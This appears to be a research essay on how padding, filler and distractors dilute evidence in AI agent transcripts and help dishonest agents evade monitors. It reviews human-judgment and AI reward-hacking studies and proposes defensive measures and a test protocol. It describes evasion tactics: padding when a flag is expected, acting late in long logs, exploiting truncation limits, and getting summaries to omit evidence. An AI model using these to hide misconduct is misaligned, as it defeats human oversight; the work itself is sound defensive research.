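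Padding helps a dishonest agent less when there is more evidence against it. With five incriminating items instead of two, the monitor's score starts at 0.83, and three neutral items lower it only to 0.77, so the monitor still flags the agent. Padding also helps an innocent agent if a misread command has raised its score to 0.77. An honest agent gains nothing if its score is already low. If two reassuring items put the score at 0.23, the three neutral items raise it to 0.32, and the agent passes either way.

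The incentive reverses if the overseer must be convinced that work is safe before approving it. If it approved only agents below 0.25, the trusted agent would lose approval when padding moved it from 0.23 to 0.32. Padding helps dishonest agents mainly where work goes ahead unless someone objects.

A dishonest agent gains even more if padding makes the overseer miss the incriminating step, because then the strength of the evidence doesn't matter. The same effect can hurt honest agents, since an overseer might miss the line in the instructions that authorised a suspicious-looking command.

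Verbosity bias can benefit honest and dishonest agents alike. If two debaters are equally wordy, neither gains an advantage over the other, but a debater who cut back alone would be at a disadvantage, so both have a reason to keep padding.

Padding can also hurt an agent if the monitor flags records based on their highest-scoring segment, because each extra segment could trigger a false alarm. But if the operator compensates by raising the threshold for long records, padding again helps agents with something to hide.

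### Bad news among minor details

Drug adverts in the United States have to list common minor side effects as well as severe ones. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) tested whether listing the minor ones makes a drug seem less risky, in six experiments with 3,059 participants. In the largest, 804 people heard either a real 78-second advert for an antidepressant or a version three seconds shorter that left out nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Those who heard the full advert rated the drug's side effects as less severe (5.43 against 5.62 on a seven-point scale). Across the experiments, listing the minor side effects lowered severity ratings by about 0.29 standard deviations, a small but consistent effect.

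People who heard the full advert seem to have given the major side effects less weight rather than overlooked them. They remembered more of these side effects than the other participants did (3.18 against 2.78).

The wording of the question might explain some of this effect. Someone asked how serious a drug's side effects are could reasonably average over the list, and dry mouth lowers the average. But participants also rated the overall risk of using the drug as lower, and in one experiment they rated the drug as safer to take, even though an extra side effect can't make a drug safer.

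The benefit to the manufacturer is less certain. Mentioning the minor side effects did not directly make any of the drugs more attractive. Sivanathan and Kakkar found only an indirect link, in which people who thought the side effects were milder also liked the drug more.

In the last experiment, printing the major side effects in large bold red type removed the dilution. Severity ratings were 5.85 with the major effects alone, 5.52 with the minor ones added in the same type, and 5.84 when the major ones were highlighted. Highlighting them required knowing which side effects were major, but an overseer reading a transcript often doesn't know which steps matter.

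In four studies with 2,535 participants, McHugh and Igou (2025, *The Moral Dilution Effect*) found that irrelevant details made judgments of people's moral character less extreme, for both good and bad actors. The effect was more robust for bad actors, which suggests that irrelevant details help wrongdoers more reliably than they hurt people who behave well. The details did not work by making the person seem more human. This makes the result more relevant to AI agents, since irrelevant material such as a file listing is unlikely to make an agent seem more human. However, the participants judged character from a description, whereas a monitor first has to establish what happened.

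In one of the experiments by Eilifsen and colleagues, auditors similarly gave lower estimates of fraud risk when they saw favourable but supposedly irrelevant facts. In all three settings, the party with bad news to report was judged more favourably.

### Padding as evidence of dishonesty

The overseer can also treat the padding itself as evidence. Suppose dishonest agents pad 60% of their records and honest agents pad 30%. A padded record has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.30 = 2, which doubles the odds of dishonesty. An unpadded record has a ratio of 0.40 / 0.70, or about 0.57, so it is mild evidence of honesty.

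If only 1% of agents are dishonest, doubling the odds of dishonesty raises the probability to only about 2%. But doubling the odds can change the outcome when the probability is already near a threshold. The table shows the probability of dishonesty that an averaging monitor would give two agents. The padding is the same three neutral items as before. In the last column, the monitor also notices the padding and doubles the odds.

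| Evidence against the agent | No padding | Padding, unnoticed | Padding, noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Moderate | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

With a threshold of 0.70, the agent facing moderate evidence is flagged only if it pads and the monitor notices. The agent facing strong evidence is flagged if it doesn't pad, so padding can't leave it worse off. Padding therefore makes most sense for an agent that already expects a flag. If those agents are the main ones to pad, a padded record is stronger evidence than a ratio of 2 implies.

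A slight difference in how often dishonest and honest agents pad their records can cancel the benefit of padding. If dishonest agents pad 60% of their records and honest agents pad 52%, the ratio is 1.15, which brings the first agent back up to 0.71, so it is flagged again.

This argument is weaker if honest agents also pad their records. Suppose that AI models pad nearly everything they write, with honest agents padding 90% of their records and dishonest ones 95%. The ratio is then only 1.06, and the first agent escapes at 0.69 even if the monitor notices the padding. The monitor also has to distinguish padding from necessary length, since a hard task produces a long record whoever does it. Companies' reports to investors raise the same problem. According to *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, studies find that managers sometimes add complexity to give more precise information and sometimes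 to make a report harder to understand.

Developers who know that monitors distrust padding can train honest agents to be brief, which would make padding a stronger sign of dishonesty. If honest agents cut their padding from 30% of records to 10%, the ratio would rise from 2 to 6, and dishonest agents would have to be brief as well or stand out. Judges with verbosity bias would discourage this brevity by giving honest agents less credit for concise writing, so an agent that faces both kinds of overseer has no obviously safe length.

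### Whether overseers notice

The argument also holds only if overseers ask why an interested party has included something. The game in Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins's *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* shows how this can work. Participants judged whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, averaged more than 5 inches. A contestant who could see all five and profited from a particular verdict chose one stick to reveal.

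Suppose a contestant who wants the verdict "longer" reveals a 6-inch stick, which on its own is weak evidence for "longer". If the contestant always shows the longest stick available, the other four are no longer than 6 inches, and the average is probably below 5. Among participants who expected contestants to choose this way, weak evidence moved the average judgment to 34.7, on a scale where 50 was neutral and higher numbers favoured the contestant. The other 238 participants averaged 50.1. The researchers measured these expectations rather than assigning them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

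*The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows mathematically that even a perfectly rational observer can lose confidence in a claim after seeing weak evidence for it, if people report their results selectively. The same reasoning could apply to filler in a debate speech, though less well to an automatically recorded log.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, ran an experiment much closer to padding. In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully to a receiver. The sender could report it as a single number or have a computer split it into as many as 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to it. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

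In theory, nobody should gain from a complicated report. A sender with the number 10 would report it simply, so receivers would assume that anyone who sent a complicated report had a lower number. A sender with a 9 would then also want to report simply, and so on down to 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

The 294 players only partly followed this pattern over 30 rounds. More than 72% of senders with a 1 or 2 used at least 15 numbers, and more than 72% of those with a 9 or 10 used five or fewer. A complicated report therefore usually meant a low secret number, as the theory predicts, but receivers did not lower their guesses enough in response. Their guesses were too high by an average of 1.18 when the secret number was 1 and by 0.94 when it was 2. Some of this error is unavoidable because nobody could guess below 1, but receivers also guessed too high when senders used complicated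 reports to hide middling numbers. Senders gained from concealment even though players learned the true number after every round.

Receivers seem to have guessed too high partly because they misjudged the senders or themselves. Jin and colleagues found that 12.6% of players overestimated the typical number behind a complicated report, and 33.8% overestimated their score on a test of adding up such numbers. Both groups tended to overshoot by more than other players did. A receiver who quickly adds up 20 numbers and gets 7 should suspect a mistake, because senders with a 7 seldom write such long reports. Someone who is sure of their arithmetic won't allow for that. An overseer who feels sure they read a long transcript properly could make the same error.

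The comparison is limited because receivers had to add up every number, while an overseer can skip filler once they recognise it. But receivers also knew that the sender had chosen the length, which made the signal easier to read than it would be in a transcript, and they got far better feedback than a transcript reviewer is likely to get.

In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) found that senders also profited from vague reports by misleading receivers who didn't think strategically. When the researchers required precise reports, messages became easier to interpret, but fewer senders disclosed anything. An agent that can't hide bad news in text may leave it out instead.

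AI overseers seem able to allow for a speaker's motives, but they do so unreliably in realistic text. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a counting game in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* Both models shifted their answers less towards another player's deliberate advice than towards an answer they had secretly observed. In a second test, models judged recommendations from speakers who differed in how much they cared about the listener and how much they stood to earn. Judgments from models that answered without extended reasoning correlated with a rational listener's at more than 0.78, compared with only 0.32–0.72 for reasoning models.

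When models judged products from 300 real sponsored adverts in YouTube videos, the correlation fell below 0.2. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to extra information distracting the models from the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. Prompts that emphasised intentions and incentives helped substantially. Padding might therefore reduce suspicion, even though it ought to increase it. The two models in the counting game are now several generations old, so current monitors may do better.

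### Whether training produces padding

An agent can learn to pad its answers without intending to deceive anyone. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, so if a judge favours longer answers, training against that judge can produce them. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model raises its score without doing the task better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking.

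Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical and science questions. An AI judge scored its answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. Answers became much longer during training. After the model was trained on medical questions with an accurate judge, a panel of three stronger models compared its answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the new answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and relevance by 1.10.

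The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should include and only 8.6% to errors or content it should avoid. This weighting rewards a model for adding text much more than for cutting it. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on differently weighted rubrics, so they can't show that the imbalance caused the answers to grow longer. The longer answers also made more factual claims, including more false ones, so the extra text was not pure filler.

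Other training experiments had similar results. *RLAR* (2026) reports that models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers 30% longer than those of models trained partly on rule-based rewards. In *CoRe* (2026), a model that rewrote search queries for a video service learned to add clauses mentioning several things the user might have meant, because the extra keywords slightly raised its scores.

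How much padding a model learns depends on the reward. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a model trained with one rubric-based reward ended 133 of 541 answers with a summary or an assessment of its own work, compared with 10 for the original model. A different rubric-based reward produced 17 such endings. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) compared a model trained on a standard reward model's preferences with one trained on explicit criteria that included conciseness. Correcting benchmark scores for style lowered the first model's score by 4.8 points and raised the second's by 2.8.

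Training can also make answers shorter. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a model rewarded only for making well-supported statements quickly learned to write less, since that was the safest way to avoid unsupported ones. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model trained against a flawed judge ended up writing very short, empty answers that the judge accepted. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank to almost nothing when only the final answer earned reward, but grew without limit when the researchers rewarded the reasoning and removed a penalty for length.

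Two controlled experiments help explain which habits a model picks up. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a small model a bonus whenever its answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. On instruction-following tasks, it discovered the rewarded words after 116 training steps, but took 478 to discover self-praise. Early in training, the rewarded words appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise appeared more often in bad ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that models find a rewarded feature sooner if it tends to appear in good answers. They didn't test length, but longer answers are often better, so a model should easily discover a bonus for length.

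Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which of a judge's flaws a model would exploit first. For each kind of worthless answer, they multiplied how often the model already produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main training runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the kind with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first exploit correctly in only six. The study used one small model on maths problems, and the researchers first had to teach it to produce the worthless answers because it almost never did so naturally. Models already pad their writing often, so by this reasoning they would quickly learn to exploit a judge that rewards padding.

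These experiments show that models learn to pad when padding earns reward, but not that they pad to mislead. None of them tested whether a model pads more when it has misconduct to hide. If a model pads only because judges reward length, it should pad about as much whether or not it has misbehaved. More padding after misconduct would suggest that the model is trying to conceal it.

Training an agent against a monitor could make deliberate padding harder to distinguish from ordinary padding. If the monitor missed padded misconduct more often than unpadded misconduct, training would reinforce misconduct combined with padding, even if the agent never reasoned about concealment. Ordinary padding can also protect a dishonest agent that isn't using it to hide anything. If honest and dishonest agents pad equally often, a monitor can't use padding to tell them apart, but the padding still dilutes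 the evidence against the dishonest ones.

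## Designing and testing oversight that resists padding

A measure that protects an overseer from one effect of padding may do nothing about another. For example, a word limit reduces the credit a judge can give for length, but it doesn't help a monitor find one bad command in an automatically recorded log. The table lists the main options and the harms each one addresses.

| Harm | Measures | Main cost |
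|---|---|---|
| Real evidence gets too little weight | Remove filler before the judgment, or reset the threshold | The filter may remove evidence |
| The overseer misses the decisive step | Extract the important actions, or score segments separately | Lost context, or more false alarms |
| The overseer misreads a distractor | Supply the instructions that explain it, or let an opponent reply | More to read |
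| The judge gives credit for length | Limit words, or correct scores for length | Honest explanations suffer too |

### Ignoring irrelevant material and removing it

The simplest measure is to tell the overseer to ignore irrelevant material. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Kemmelmeier, 2004) tested this in three experiments with 259 people. Instructions to separate diagnostic from nondiagnostic information did not reduce dilution. Dilution disappeared only when participants removed the nondiagnostic items before making their judgment. This counts against the conversational explanation of dilution, because people who have identified facts as irrelevant should no longer assume that those facts matter.

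Language models behave similarly. Hong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EXCISE*, added a distracting sentence to medical exam questions. In one case, the sentence said the patient's aunt had a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers, and Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer from "smudge cells" to "teardrop cells". The model's written reasoning called the parrot a red herring but then used it as a clue.

Hong and colleagues compared several remedies on three small models. The table shows the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

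| Remedy | Questions with a distractor | Questions without one |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore irrelevant content | −0.5 to −0.2 | +0.2 to +0.6 |
| Have the model rewrite the case first | +2.8 to +15.0 | −0.6 to +0.9 |
| Block the model's attention to a suspect sentence | +16.7 to +22.8 | −2.1 to −1.5 |

Rewriting helped only when the new version left out the distractor. If the distractor survived, accuracy rose by at most 0.9 points.

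The blocking method finds the sentence that most influences the answer, then blocks it only if the model's internal representations mark it as out of place in the case. The second check matters because the most influential sentence is often a key medical finding, and accuracy on clean questions fell by 7.9 to 10.2 points when the check was omitted. With the check included, the gains outweigh the losses if more than about 7–11% of questions contain a distractor. The true break-even point is probably higher, since the researchers chose distractors that were especially good at misleading another model.

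A monitor couldn't safely copy this method, because a sentence that doesn't fit with the rest of an agent's record may describe misconduct, whereas in a medical case it is usually a distractor.

Training may offer some protection without a filter. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents cut a model's scores on factual questions by 30–40%, and that training on examples with irrelevant context reduced the loss to 10%.

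### Extracting the evidence first

Two studies of monitors come closer to testing filler in agent records than those described earlier. *Classifier Context Rot* reports that Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed a coding agent's dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than when they appeared alone. Periodic reminders throughout the transcript recovered part of the loss. An agent could exploit this weakness by waiting until late in a long session, without writing any filler. The miss rate doesn't show whether the monitors lost sensitivity or became more reluctant to flag anything.

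In the other study, *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), long records made monitors too suspicious of honest agents. The researchers lengthened records of an agent paying a user's debts, mainly by inserting email and file searches. Seven Claude models rated how suspicious the records were on a scale from 1 to 5. On records of more than 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave honest and dishonest agents almost the same average score.

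The researchers then split the work between two models. One extracted the relevant facts into a short "ledger", and the other judged the ledger without seeing the full record. For most kinds of misconduct, dishonest agents now scored over 1.5 points higher than honest ones, even on the longest records. But the extraction model had an advantage, because it received separate instructions for each of the four kinds of misconduct, while the ordinary monitor had only a general prompt. Filler also can't explain all of the original failure. In records where the agent split a forbidden payment into smaller ones, the inserted material made up only 6% of the longest records, compared with 10% of the shortest.

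In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage by having a model summarise each record before it knew what rules a monitor would check. They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a record that breaks a rule gets a higher suspicion score than one that doesn't (0.5 is chance). On rules that required combining several facts, a model with 12 billion parameters scored 0.777 when it read the summary and 0.706 when it read the full record. A model with 31 billion parameters scored 0.713 with the full record.

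Giving the 12-billion-parameter model the full log of actions as well as the summary lowered its score from 0.777 to 0.691. This is some of the best evidence that extra text can worsen a monitor's performance, but the log contained relevant details as well as filler.

Summaries did worse than full records when the evidence was in long outputs. On records of agents operating computers, the same model scored 0.770 with the summary and 0.896 with the full record, because the summaries left out important file contents and command outputs. Summaries also did worse on two rules that depended on the content of messages or on what the user had asked for.

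A filter helps only if it keeps enough of the decisive steps. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of misconduct when it reads everything. If a filter keeps the decisive step in 85% of records, and the monitor then catches 92% of those cases, the combined rate is 0.85 × 0.92, or 78%, which is slightly worse than without the filter even though the monitor itself has improved. In an audit of 611 actions involving a recipient, amount or file, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the summary recorded that detail alongside the action only 71% of the time. They did not test agents that try to make the summary omit evidence, as a dishonest agent would.

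Operators can limit this risk by keeping the original record and having a monitor read a random sample in full. Nagarajan and colleagues also found no significant difference between using their summaries and having the monitor read the full record and list the relevant actions before deciding. The latter method does not rely on an earlier summary, but each check used about 30,000 tokens instead of 2,100.

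Summaries can also include events that never happened. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes invented or overstated entries in summaries that agents use as memory, and proposes checking each entry against its source. This would catch false additions but not omissions, because an omitted step has no entry to check.

Even a fairly good filter may not help much with distractors. In Gao and colleagues' filtering experiment, removing misleading passages worked clearly better than removing random ones only in the last cut, from 47,000 tokens to 27,000, when the misleading share fell from 44% to 3%.

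### Word limits

Word limits directly restrict padding, and the main debate experiments used them. None of those experiments varied the amount of filler while keeping the useful content the same, so the effect of a limit on accuracy is unknown.

A tight length limit can also favour a debater who makes many misleading claims, because such claims take more words to answer than to make. A separate allowance for replies would help, and so would a limit on the number of claims.

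For agents, a length limit makes more sense on the final report than on the log, because a short report saves the overseer time while cutting the log destroys evidence. But the limit gives a dishonest agent an excuse to leave out bad news. An operator could require every report to list certain facts regardless of length, such as deleted files and departures from the instructions, and then compare that list with the log.

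If a log is too long for a monitor to read, removing exact repetition is fairly safe. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a tool that fits each log into a fixed number of characters. It removes duplicate outputs but keeps the order of the steps and evidence of failures. A fixed limit could still give agents a reason to pad. For example, if a simpler tool divided 40,000 characters equally among the steps, a 50-step log would get 800 characters per step. An agent that added 350 trivial steps would reduce this to 100, which might cut off the incriminating part of a command.

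### Checklists and scoring rubrics

Checklists direct attention to the evidence that matters, but how well they work depends heavily on which checks they contain. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), AI judges without a checklist passed every correct report, but also passed 75–100% of reports that had missed a finding, because nobody had asked them to check for completeness. With six hand-written checks, judges passed 95.8% of correct reports and caught every flaw. With automatically generated checks, they passed only 0–4.2% of correct reports.

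Long checklists can be too strict if a report has to pass every item. If each of 12 items wrongly fails 5% of correct reports, and the errors are independent, the full checklist fails 46% of correct reports. The items can also affect each other. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that an AI judge's verdict on one item changes with the other items it judges at the same time. Judging each item separately avoids this, but the judge may have to reread the whole record for every item.

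A dishonest agent that knows what is on the checklist can write its record to match. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that rubrics and reference answers made AI judges more accurate on ordinary samples but less accurate on samples altered to mislead the judges. Checklists that reward only what an answer includes also encourage padding, so they should have items that penalise irrelevant content.

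There is less evidence that checklists help people ignore filler. In Wood's experiment, auditors who used a checklist showed slightly more dilution than those who didn't. Liu and colleagues recommend checklists for human debate judges, based on proposals for courtroom judges, but did not test them. Among their participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. A checklist could direct judges to physical evidence, but it might not produce the same benefit, because the study used only four stories and the physical evidence in them may have happened to point to the right suspect more often.

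### How courts exclude evidence

US federal courts exclude irrelevant evidence, under Rule 402 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, rather than rely on jurors to ignore it. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, which is close to requiring a likelihood ratio other than 1. Rule 403 also lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion, delay, wasted time or needless repetition substantially outweighs its value.

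In a jury trial, the judge makes these decisions so that the jury does not hear the excluded evidence. Kemmelmeier's results support keeping evidence from jurors over asking them to disregard it. An AI oversight system could likewise use one model to remove material and another to reach the verdict. Rule 403 favours admitting evidence unless the risks *substantially* outweigh its value, and a filter could similarly keep any passage when it is unclear whether to remove it.

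In a trial, lawyers for each side can explain why a piece of evidence matters before the judge excludes it, and a higher court can later review the decision. Most monitoring systems lack this safeguard, but an operator could imitate it by having a second model argue for restoring deleted passages. The court rules are a precedent for this procedure, but they don't show that it makes verdicts more accurate.

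### Judging the strongest evidence first

An overseer may be able to reduce dilution by changing the order in which it considers the evidence, without removing any of it. In *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment*, Luan, Schooler and Tan (2020) had people estimate the prices of diamonds from their weight and colour. Weight predicted price much better than colour did. In one study, 192 students either saw both facts together or made an estimate from one fact and revised it after seeing the other.

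The researchers scored each student by the correlation between their estimates and the true prices. Compared with students who saw both facts together, those who saw the weight first scored about 0.06 higher, while those who saw the colour first did no better, as expected if a weak first cue dilutes a strong one. But the difference between the weight-first and colour-first groups was not quite significant (p = 0.060).

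Other results suggest that dilution is only part of the explanation. Judging one cue at a time also helped people estimate the fuel economy of cars from two equally useful cues, where dilution should not occur. Luan and colleagues think the procedure mainly made people more consistent, because they no longer had to combine different kinds of information at once. Professional car salespeople improved in both studies that tested them. Jewellers improved in one of two studies, and those in the other were already accurate and did not improve.

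These results apply more to weak evidence than to filler, since colour does affect the price of diamonds of the same weight. A monitor also doesn't know in advance which step is most informative, whereas the students could learn which cue was better from feedback after every estimate. A monitor could first find the most suspicious steps, then judge those before reading the rest. It should probably not give a new score after every passage, because many participants in the Siena experiment returned to 50% when they had to state a belief after an irrelevant clue.

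### A test that an oversight team could run

A team can find out which measures it needs by giving its overseer the same transcripts with and without padding. It could start with 200 pairs of short transcripts, each about 10,000 tokens long. In one transcript of each pair, the agent commits misconduct, and in the other it performs an innocent version of the same step, such as paying the right person instead of the wrong one. Replacing the step instead of deleting it keeps the two transcripts the same length.

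The team then makes three longer versions of every transcript.

| Version | Added material | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler | Routine output unrelated to the misconduct | Length and irrelevance together |
| Distractors | Authorised actions that look suspicious | Misreading of irrelevant material |
| Necessary work | Extra steps that the task requires | Length without irrelevance |

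Both transcripts in a pair should receive identical filler or distractors. The added text then has a likelihood ratio of 1 by design, so the team doesn't have to rely on opinion about what is irrelevant.

The team should report results for neutral filler and distractors separately. Alloula and colleagues found that completely irrelevant explanations barely affected most safety judges' scores, so pooling the two could hide a serious weakness to distractors. Distractors should also vary in how closely they resemble misconduct. Lee and colleagues found that models reasoned for longer and were less accurate when distractors were more similar to the question.

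The version lengthened with necessary work is the hardest to create. One option is to give the agent 20 payments to make instead of two, with at most one of them wrong, though even an ideal reader would then lose some certainty. Adding blank spaces would be easier, but models may react to them in unusual ways.

Each version should come in several lengths, such as 25,000, 100,000 and 400,000 tokens, with the decisive step near the beginning, middle or end. Testing every combination would take 10,800 readings and almost 2 billion tokens, so a team may vary the position at only one length. Using fewer transcripts would also save tokens, but small samples give very imprecise results. If d′ is about 2.6, its margin of error is roughly 0.3 with 200 pairs and 1.1 with 20.

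### When to change the threshold and when to change the procedure

The team should report both d′ and the position of the threshold, which it can calculate as

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2.

A positive c means the overseer is reluctant to flag transcripts, and a negative c means it flags them readily. These invented results show how to interpret the two numbers.

| Version | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
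|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Neutral filler | 75% | 3% | 2.56 | 0.60 |
| Necessary work | 78% | 4% | 2.52 | 0.49 |
| Distractors | 85% | 35% | 1.42 | −0.33 |

Neutral filler leaves d′ unchanged but moves the threshold, so the team needs a new threshold for long transcripts. The old one still works for short transcripts. Using a separate threshold also protects against agents that pad only when they have misbehaved, because the team then compares their transcripts with other long ones.

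This solution suits both padded tasks and ordinary long tasks only because, in the table, necessary work shifts the threshold almost as much as filler does. If necessary work had no effect, lowering the threshold enough to offset the filler would raise the false alarm rate for honest agents with long tasks from 10% to about 25%, and the team would do better to remove the filler first.

Distractors have lowered d′, and restoring a 90% hit rate would mean flagging about 44% of honest agents. The team needs a new reading procedure, and can use the monitor's errors to choose one. If the monitor flags actions that the user had authorised, it could check the instructions before giving a score. If it misses steps in the middle of long records, reminders or shorter segments may help. The team should also calculate AUC, because d′ can mislead when the scores for good and bad transcripts are not equally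 spread out.

A total doesn't show how many individual verdicts changed. Suppose padding reduces the number of dishonest agents that a monitor catches from 180 out of 200 to 150. The monitor may have lost 30 correct verdicts, or it may have lost 50 and gained 20. In the second case, 35% of its verdicts on these agents changed, so they have become much less consistent. Some verdicts would change even without padding, so the monitor should also read the original transcripts twice as a baseline.

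Human reviewers would remember a transcript they had already read, so a different group of people should judge each version. In a test of debates, the team should pad the correct side's arguments in half of the debates and the wrong side's in the other half. The opponent should also see the padding before it replies, which did not happen in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

The same transcripts can test a filter. The team should record how often the filter keeps the decisive step, and how often the monitor catches that step when it is kept, because a single accuracy figure would not show whether the filter or the monitor had failed. Filler that the team writes in advance tests only accidental padding. To test deliberate padding, the team could tell an agent how the filter works and reward it for hiding misconduct, then measure how many of its decisive steps still reach the monitor.
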